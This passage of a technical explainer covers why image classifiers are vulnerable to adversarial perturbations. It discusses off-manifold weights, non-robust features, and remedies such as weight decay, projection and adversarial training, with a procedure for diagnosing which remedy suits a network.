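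They also approximated the manifolds of real image datasets with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. They split adversarial perturbations into parts along and across this approximate manifold. In one example, the part along the manifold began to open the loops of an 8, making it look more like a 2. In another, it coloured the grass around a plane blue, which seems to move the image towards a picture of a ship. In their examples, the parts along the manifold barely changed the network's scores, while the parts across it were almost enough on their own to change the label.

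Attacks confined to the manifold needed much larger changes to succeed than attacks confined to the off-manifold directions. The off-manifold attacks needed only slightly larger changes than unrestricted ones. However, an autoencoder loses fine detail, so some changes that count as off-manifold in this test may affect real textures that the autoencoder failed to reproduce.

### Features that predict the label but are easy to change

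The best-known rival explanation attributes adversarial examples to such fine patterns. In 2019 Ilyas and others proposed that images contain *non-robust features*, patterns that people don't notice but a network can use to predict the label. An attacker can alter these patterns without visibly changing the image. On this view, the network's weights reflect real regularities in the data.

The main evidence is an experiment that Shamir and colleagues describe in a simplified form with two classes:

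1. Train a network on pictures of cats and guacamole.
2. Perturb every training picture until the network gives it the other label.
3. Train a second network, with new random weights, only on the perturbed pictures and their new labels.
4. Test the second network on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

In step 3, every picture that looks like a cat has the label "guacamole", and vice versa. Yet the second network labels many unaltered test pictures correctly. Ilyas and others explain that the perturbations contain the non-robust features of the new class, which the second network learned.

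If leftover random weights were the only explanation, we would expect the opposite result. If the perturbations used only directions in which real pictures do not vary, those directions would carry no information about unaltered pictures. The second network would have to label unaltered pictures by their visible content, which training had paired with the wrong labels.

Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation instead. The first network's boundary passes just below the cats and just above the guacamole pictures. The perturbations push the cats down and the guacamole pictures up through it. When the second network learns the new labels, its boundary bends back between the perturbed pictures and the original ones, to roughly where the first network's boundary was. They support this with a schematic drawing but don't measure the two boundaries. They also say that their account and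 the one based on non-robust features may be complementary descriptions of the same phenomenon.

Leftover weights also don't easily explain why a perturbation made for one network often misleads another. Two networks that start from independent random weights have unrelated leftover parts. In 631 unused directions, two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 1/√631, or 0.04, so a perturbation based on the first network's leftover weights would have only about 4 percent as much effect on the second. Explanations based on cluster shifts or non-robust features don't have this problem, because every network trained on the same data can learn them. Shamir and colleagues call the transfer of perturbations between networks the main question their account leaves open.

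### Tests in deeper networks in 2025 and 2026

A 2025 explanation involves *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features must share directions. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Moving a point by 1 against the direction of one feature raises each of the other two by 0.5. An attacker can use this interference to activate a feature that is absent from the picture.

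*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested the idea in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, which represent each image patch with 384 numbers. Stronger penalties on large weights made the networks use fewer effective dimensions, and the predicted interference effects appeared as the effective dimensions decreased. The paper suggests that such penalties may make networks more vulnerable to attacks that exploit interference. In the flat-subspace model, by contrast, a weight penalty shrinks the weights that the training data leave undetermined, which makes the network more robust to off-manifold perturbations.

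Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined the inputs that a network labels with confidence. For each class, they started from random noise and changed the pixels until the network gave that class a probability above 90 percent. They repeated this many times and measured how many directions the resulting images varied in. Their measure, the *participation ratio*, is

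(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

where the variances are those along the images' main directions of variation. Equal variance in 20 directions and none elsewhere gives 20. For CLIP, they used a threshold on similarity to a caption instead of a probability.

| Network | Ambient dimension | Images that the network accepts | Real images of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 3,060 | About 10 |
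| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 250 | About 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | About 2,650 | About 10 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | Over 135,000 | About 20 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | Over 130,000 | About 20 |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 94.8 percent of unmodified test images correctly but none under attack. The images it accepted as cats or trucks looked like noise to people. The images CLIP accepted as matches for a meaningless string of letters varied in about as many directions as those it accepted for "a photo of a bedroom".

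Salvatore and colleagues argue that if the images a network accepts as cats fill almost the whole input space, every picture of a dog must lie close to one of them. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the networks with higher accuracy under attack had lower participation ratios, and random images lay farther from the regions these networks accepted. In the most robust networks, a few classes with especially low ratios produced recognizable images of horses, dogs and deer.

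The two measurements are not independent, however. In a fragile network, the search reaches the required confidence after a tiny change, so its results are still almost pure noise, which varies about equally in every direction. A high participation ratio therefore partly reflects how close the accepted region is to the starting points. The comparison also can't establish that reducing the number of dimensions would make a network robust, because the training methods that made some of these networks more robust may also have reduced the number of dimensions.

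The results fit the idea that training examples constrain a network mainly near the data manifold, so it can make confident predictions elsewhere. But Salvatore and colleagues did not trace those predictions to particular weights, so the results don't show whether the predictions come from leftover random weights or from weights that the data determine.

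## Reducing the weakness that undetermined weights leave

If the training data do not determine a weight, zero is usually its safest value, because the input it multiplies then has no effect. A developer can make such weights small before training, shrink them during training, or remove them afterwards. The benefit depends on how much of a network's weakness comes from these weights, and researchers disagree about that.

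### Smaller initial weights

In the flat-subspace model of Melamed and colleagues, the part of each weight vector at right angles to the data keeps its random starting value, so smaller starting values leave less for an attacker to use. Suppose the starting weights have standard deviation β. With high probability, the gradient of the output at right angles to the data is then at most

β√(2kℓ/m)

at any point in the subspace, where k of the m hidden units are active and ℓ directions are unused. The usual choice is β = 1/√d, with d the number of inputs. For MNIST, with 631 unused directions and half the units active, this gives a limit of 0.90. Melamed and colleagues also consider β = 1/(d√2), which makes the starting weights about 40 times smaller and lowers the limit to 0.023. If the gradient stayed that small, bringing an output of 1 down to zero would take an off-manifold move of length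 44, longer than the change from an all-white image to an all-black one.

They tested this on a three-layer network by dividing the first layer's initial weights by increasingly large factors. The training images were MNIST digits projected onto their 32 main directions, so the data lay exactly in a flat subspace. After training, they attacked 200 points in three ways: within the subspace, at right angles to it, and without restriction. With smaller initial weights, attacks at right angles to the subspace and unrestricted attacks had to move the points farther. Attacks within the subspace needed almost the same distance as before.

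Only the first layer needs smaller initial weights. Dividing every layer's initial weights by 40 in a ten-layer ReLU network without biases would divide its initial output by 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶, leaving almost no signal for training.

### A penalty on squared weights

A developer can also add ½λ‖w‖² to the training loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With step size η, each training step then multiplies the leftover part of every weight vector by 1 − ηλ, so after T steps it is (1 − ηλ)^T times its initial size. The data counteract this shrinking only in directions that affect the training outputs.

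At ordinary settings, weight decay may shrink the undetermined weights too slowly to matter. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, shrinking them 40-fold takes about 36,800 steps, or 61 passes through MNIST in batches of 100 images. If λ is 100 times smaller, it takes about 6,100 passes. A much larger λ also shrinks the weights that the network needs.

In small experiments with 7 points on a line and 25 points on a plane, Melamed and colleagues found that both remedies moved the boundary away from the data. The gains were only slight in simulations by Haldar and colleagues, where the clusters are shifted slightly off the manifold and these shifts help predict the label. A weight penalty removes weights that don't help reduce the loss, but training keeps a weight that reduces the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. Trying a stronger penalty is therefore an easy way to tell which explanation fits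 a particular network better.

### Projecting inputs onto the data manifold

Another remedy removes the off-manifold part of each image before the network runs. Let Πx be the part of x that lies in the subspace of the training data. A classifier that computes f(Πx) can't react to anything that Π removes. For a flat subspace, this takes no extra computation in use, because

w·(Πx) = (Πw)·x

and the developer can project the first layer's weight vectors once, after training.

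Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have equal values in the training data, and a linear model gives them the weights 1.5 and −0.5. Its output on the data is their shared value. Projection replaces both weights with 0.5, which leaves every training output unchanged. At the input (1, 1), the distance to the boundary rises from 0.63 to 1.41, because the model no longer responds when one pixel rises and the other falls by the same amount.

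Real images don't lie exactly in a flat subspace, so the developer must decide how much to discard. Keeping 95 percent of the variance requires 153 of 784 directions for MNIST and, according to Melamed and colleagues, 216 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The discarded 5 percent may include fine details that distinguish classes, or features of rare images. Projection also doesn't protect against attacks within the subspace.

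For a curved manifold, the developer needs a learned model, such as an image generator, to find the nearest realistic image. Melamed and colleagues list three experimental defences of this kind from 2017 and 2018. The added model is also a neural network, so an attacker who knows about it can look for an image that the classifier gets wrong after the model has cleaned it. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke several published defences that had only made the gradient useless to standard attacks. Testing projection therefore requires an *adaptive attack*, one designed for the particular defence.

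### Noise in the unused directions

Training with noise penalizes steep gradients, but noise in every direction also hides the content of the image. A developer can avoid this by adding noise only at right angles to the data. For a linear model with squared error, noise of standard deviation σ in those directions adds exactly

σ²‖ŵ‖²

to the average loss, where ŵ is the leftover part of the weights. This equals a squared-weight penalty with λ = 2σ² that applies to the leftover part alone. With σ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a 40-fold reduction takes about 1,800 steps, and the useful weights are free to stay large.

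Noise could also help with the cluster shifts that Haldar and colleagues describe. If an off-manifold input is 0.1 for every positive example and −0.1 for every negative one, noise with σ = 0.5 makes it a poor predictor, so training gives it less weight. As with ordinary noise training, a classifier trained on probabilities benefits less. In the closest experiments, by Sutton and colleagues, large noise in all directions did little against adversarial attacks.

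### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for the most damaging perturbation of each training image and trains on the result. It minimizes the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y).

The usual search method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which takes many small steps that raise the loss and, after each step, moves the perturbation back within the limit ε.

This gives the unused weights a training signal. In a linear model where no input may change by more than ε, the worst perturbation lowers the output for a positive example from w·x to

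w·x − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … ).

The earlier model has two useful weights of 1 and −1 and 100 unused weights of 0.5 or −0.5. An example with an output of 1 has an ordinary loss of 0.31, whatever the unused weights are. With ε = 0.02, the worst-case output is 1 − 0.02 × 52 = −0.04, and the worst-case loss is 0.71. Setting the unused weights to zero lowers that loss to 0.32, so adversarial training pushes them towards zero.

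Haldar and colleagues give a geometric version of this argument. The perturbed images fill a region with as many dimensions as the input space, which removes the gap between the intrinsic and ambient dimensions that an attacker could exploit. They did not test this, and they note that a higher-dimensional region takes many more examples to represent. A finite training set can't fill such a region, but adversarial training may still work because it concentrates on the perturbations that currently do the most damage.

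In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, a standard convolutional network. Under a PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255, accuracy was 0.05 percent after ordinary training and 44.9 percent after adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 92.9 to 80.1 percent. It also took far more computation, because each update required ten attack steps.

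Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into the ordinary error on unmodified images and the *boundary error*. The boundary error counts images that the network labels correctly but are close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to succeed. If a network misclassifies 15 of 100 images and an attacker can make it misclassify 30 more, the error under attack is 45%. Their training method, TRADES, lets the developer choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up for a smaller boundary error. It won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions.

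Results have improved considerably since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. In 2024 Bartoldson and others reported about 74 percent on CIFAR-10 with the same limit of 8/255, though newer entries may have passed this. Attacks can miss errors, so these scores are upper limits on true worst-case accuracy.

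### Whether fewer parameters mean fewer weaknesses

Making a network smaller does not necessarily remove this weakness. A linear classifier for MNIST can have just 784 weights, far fewer than the number of training images, and the weight of a border pixel that is always white is still undetermined. In the flat-subspace model, the gradient at right angles to the data depends on the share of hidden units that are active, k/m, and not on their number. With half the units active, the limit is the same for 100 units as for 10,000.

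Pruning, which sets some weights of a trained network to zero, helps only if it removes the right ones. The usual rule is to remove the smallest weights. In the example with two equal pixels, this removes the weight of −0.5, and retraining then changes the other weight from 1.5 to 1 to restore the training outputs. The distance to the boundary rises from 0.63 to 1, but projection raised it to 1.41 because it completely removed the undetermined difference between the weights. But if useful information is spread over many small weights while the unused weights are large, pruning by this rule removes the useful weights first.

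Experiments on pruning and width give mixed results. In 2018 Guo and others found that moderate pruning could make networks more robust, but heavy pruning made them less robust. Around the same time, Madry and others reported that small networks lacked the capacity to benefit from adversarial training. In 2020 Wu and others found that wider networks can be more accurate on unmodified images but less stable in their predictions when the images are perturbed, so width helps only if training also controls this instability.

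### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that, under certain assumptions, a network needs many more parameters to fit its data smoothly than to fit it at all. They measure smoothness by the *Lipschitz constant* L, the largest change in the output per unit of distance between inputs. Roughly n parameters are enough to fit n labelled points. But if the labels contain noise and the network fits them more closely than the noise would allow a correct rule to do, then

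L ≥ c√(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors, where p is the number of parameters, d is the dimension of the inputs and c is a constant that depends on the noise. Keeping L bounded as the data grow therefore takes on the order of n × d parameters.

The proof compares how unlikely a smooth function is to fit noise with how many functions the network can compute. The inputs must come from a distribution such as the uniform one on a high-dimensional sphere, where a smooth function's values typically vary by only about L/√d. The probability that a fixed smooth function matches n random labels is therefore about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A network with p parameters of limited size can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of them to fit the labels, p has to be at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

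MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, so n × d is about 47 million. L would have to be at least 28c for a network with 60,000 parameters, and at least 8.7c for one with 627,200, the size of the first layer with 800 units. Using the intrinsic dimension of 14 for d reduces n × d to 840,000. These figures are only illustrations, because MNIST's labels contain little noise and nobody knows whether its images satisfy the assumption about the distribution.

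The law gives only a necessary condition for a smooth fit, so a network with more than n × d parameters may still have steep gradients. The flat-subspace theorem describes networks that do, whatever their number of units. Extra parameters make a smooth fit possible, but training must also produce one. The law also doesn't apply to a network that doesn't fit the noise in the labels. For example, a linear function with 784 weights can be very smooth if the correct labels follow a linear rule.

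### What invariance constrains near an input

Building in a symmetry also constrains a network, but only slightly near any one input. If f is constant along an orbit, its gradient is zero in directions along the orbit. Horizontal shifts, vertical shifts, rotation and scale together give at most four such directions, so for an MNIST image the gradient can still have any size in at least 780 others. A finite group, such as quarter turns, gives no such directions because its orbits consist of separate points.

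A network whose predictions are unchanged by quarter turns is equally vulnerable in all four orientations. If a perturbation changes the network's label for an upright image, rotating both by 90 degrees gives another successful attack of the same size.

Invariance can still affect robustness indirectly, sometimes for the worse, by changing which function training finds. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) studied a task with only two training images, a white dot and a black dot on a grey background. If grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1, a linear classifier can use the pixel with the dot and place its boundary at a distance of 1 from each image. A linear classifier that is invariant to circular shifts must weight all pixels equally, so it can use only the sum of the pixel values. Lowering each of the d pixels by 1/d reduces the sum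 for the white dot from 1 to 0. This perturbation has a length of 1/√d, or 0.036 for a 28 by 28 image, which is too small to see.

Singla and colleagues proved that a certain infinitely wide convolutional network also learns this linear boundary, and finite-width networks behaved in much the same way. An invariant function can avoid the weakness, but the trained networks didn't learn one that does. For example, the sum of the largest and smallest pixel values is 1 for a white dot and −1 for a black one, wherever the dot is. Changing the sign of this sum takes a perturbation of length 0.71, regardless of the image size.

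On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, fully connected networks were more robust than shift-invariant ones, and reducing a convolutional network's shift invariance made it more robust. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ResNet and VGG networks were less robust than AlexNet and transformers, which are less invariant to shifts. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet comparison is weaker evidence because those designs also differ in many other ways.

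### Equivariant networks under attack

Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, compared ordinary and rotation-equivariant networks with the same number of parameters. They attacked both kinds with rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels, and with local distortions that bend parts of the image. The table gives the percentage of attacks that changed a correct label.

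| Images | Network | Rotations with shifts | Local distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 6.2 | 92.6 |
| MNIST | Group convolution | 3.4 | 80.1 |
| MNIST | Harmonic network | 20.5 | 77.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 88.4 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Group convolution | 70.1 | 83.1 |

A harmonic network is equivariant to rotations by any angle, but it did worst on rotated and shifted digits, mainly because of the shifts. Group convolution helped against rotations and shifts on both datasets. Dumont and colleagues found no significant benefit from any of the equivariant designs against perturbations of individual pixels. Both of the pixel attacks they used succeeded completely against nearly all the networks, so this test could have missed a modest difference.

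In October 2025 Wang and colleagues reported much larger benefits in small convolutional networks with 4 or 10 layers. Some networks had an ordinary first layer alongside a rotation-equivariant branch and a branch that processes the image at several sizes. Others used group convolution for quarter turns in every layer. They attacked the networks with PGD and with the one-step method that changes every pixel by ε. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, of the 10-layer network that used group convolution in every layer and had no adversarial training, and of an ordinary network that had adversarial training.

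| ε | Group convolution, one-step | Group convolution, PGD | Adversarially trained, one-step | Adversarially trained, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 67.1 | 52.4 | 66.1 | 54.0 |
| 0.05 | 60.2 | 37.8 | 57.3 | 42.1 |

On CIFAR-100, under PGD attacks with ε = 0.01, accuracy rose from 2.5 percent for the ordinary network to 24.7 percent with the rotation branch and 29.6 percent with both branches. But the benefit depended on the design and the data. Networks that applied the equivariant layers one after another, or combined the branches with learned weights, lost nearly all their accuracy under stronger PGD attacks. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images with ε = 0.01, average accuracy was 7.3 percent for the ordinary network, 13.6 percent with the rotation branch, and only 3.0 percent with both branches.

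These gains need to be tested against stronger attacks. An accuracy of 52 percent under PGD is remarkable for a network without adversarial training, since the undefended VGG16 of Kamath and colleagues scored 0.05 percent at almost the same limit. Wang and colleagues did not use AutoAttack or an adaptive attack, such as one with many random restarts or one that searches without gradients. They acknowledge that they tested only small datasets and common attacks.

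Their theorems don't explain the gains either. Under the first, the gradient has the same length at every point of an orbit when the transformations preserve distances, but that length could be large. Under the second, the gradient changes much more when an image moves off its orbit than when it moves along it. "Much more" is written as ≫, without a constant, so nobody can calculate a robust distance from the theorem. The second theorem is also false for some invariant functions. For example, the sum of all pixels is invariant under rotation by quarter turns, and its gradient is constant. The orbit of an image under quarter turns also has no directions to move along, so the theorem has no specific implications for the layers used in the experiments.

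### The trade-off between rotations and pixel perturbations

Kamath and colleagues tested whether one network can withstand both random rotations and pixel perturbations. They trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 in different ways and measured its accuracy on unmodified images, on images rotated by a random angle of up to 180 degrees in either direction, and under PGD at 8/255.

| Training | PGD | Unmodified | Rotated |
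|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 92.9 | 34.0 |
| With rotations | 0.0 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Adversarial | 44.9 | 80.1 | 33.1 |
| Adversarial with rotations | 32.8 | 54.6 | 53.7 |
| Adversarial, then rotations | 0.0 | 85.5 | 84.0 |
| Rotations, then adversarial | 45.8 | 81.0 | 33.2 |
| Rotations, then both in stages | 37.2 | 66.6 | 63.0 |

Training for the two kinds of robustness one after the other doesn't work, because the network loses the first while it learns the second. Training for both at once lowers accuracy by 12 points under PGD and by more than 25 points on unmodified images, compared with adversarial training alone. The last row shows the paper's remedy, which raises ε from 2/255 to 8/255 and the range of angles from 120 to 180 degrees, both in stages. Raising ε gradually seems to matter more than raising the range of angles gradually. Raising only ε, with the full range of angles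 from the start, gave 62.2 percent accuracy on unmodified images, while raising only the range of angles gave 58.1 percent.

The conflict grew gradually in the experiments as the range of training rotations widened, with small pixel perturbations changing more of the networks' predicted labels, even with group convolution. A developer who needs a network to handle only small tilts should therefore not train it on every angle.

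They also prove a trade-off for artificial data, in which one strong input equals the label with probability p and many weak inputs each carry a little information. If a classifier's accuracy under attack is at least 1 − η, its accuracy on transformed inputs is at most

ηp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.6 and an accuracy under attack of 80 percent, the limit is 30 percent. With p = 0.95, the formula gives 380 percent, which is above 100 percent and so sets no limit. The theorem therefore shows that the two goals can conflict, but not how severely they will conflict for photographs.

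### A diagnostic procedure

The split attacks of Melamed and colleagues suggest a way to find out whether these remedies suit a given network:

1. Estimate the unused directions. Find the main directions of variation in the training images and treat those beyond 95 percent of the variance as unused. Repeat the later steps with 90 and 99 percent, because the cut-off is arbitrary.
2. Measure the gradient. For a few hundred test images that the network labels correctly, compute the gradient of the *margin*, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Divide it by the margin, since doubling all the scores doubles both without moving the boundary. Then split the gradient into its parts within and outside the main directions.
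3. Attack each image within the main directions, outside them, and without restriction. Use many steps and several random starts, and record the shortest perturbation that changes the label.
4. Apply one remedy, retrain from several random starts, and measure accuracy on unmodified images and on the grid of shifts and rotations again.
5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new attacks on the retrained network, including any projection or other processing that the remedy added.

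A random vector would have about 80 percent of its squared length in the 631 of 784 directions outside the main ones. If the network's gradient has a similar share there, training has not flattened the network in those directions.

The distances from step 3 show how much a remedy could achieve. If the boundary is roughly flat near an image, they satisfy

1/D² = 1/D_in² + 1/D_out²

where D is the distance for an unrestricted attack and the other two are the distances within and outside the main directions. Suppose D_in is 3 and D_out is 1.5, so that D is about 1.34. Removing the outside weakness completely would raise D to 3 at most. If D_in were 1.5 and D_out were 3, D would again be 1.34, but the same remedy could raise it only to 1.5. Adversarial training would then be a better choice than projection or a weight penalty, because it also acts within the main directions.

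Step 5 requires new perturbations. Old ones that exploited leftover random weights will mostly fail on a network with new random weights, even if that network is just as weak. Two results suggest that the attack is missing errors: a one-step attack succeeding more often than PGD, and accuracy staying high when ε is large enough to turn any image grey. The limit ε must refer to the original pixel values. If the software divides these values by 0.25 before the network runs, a limit of 0.03 on the rescaled values allows a change of only 0.0075 in the image.
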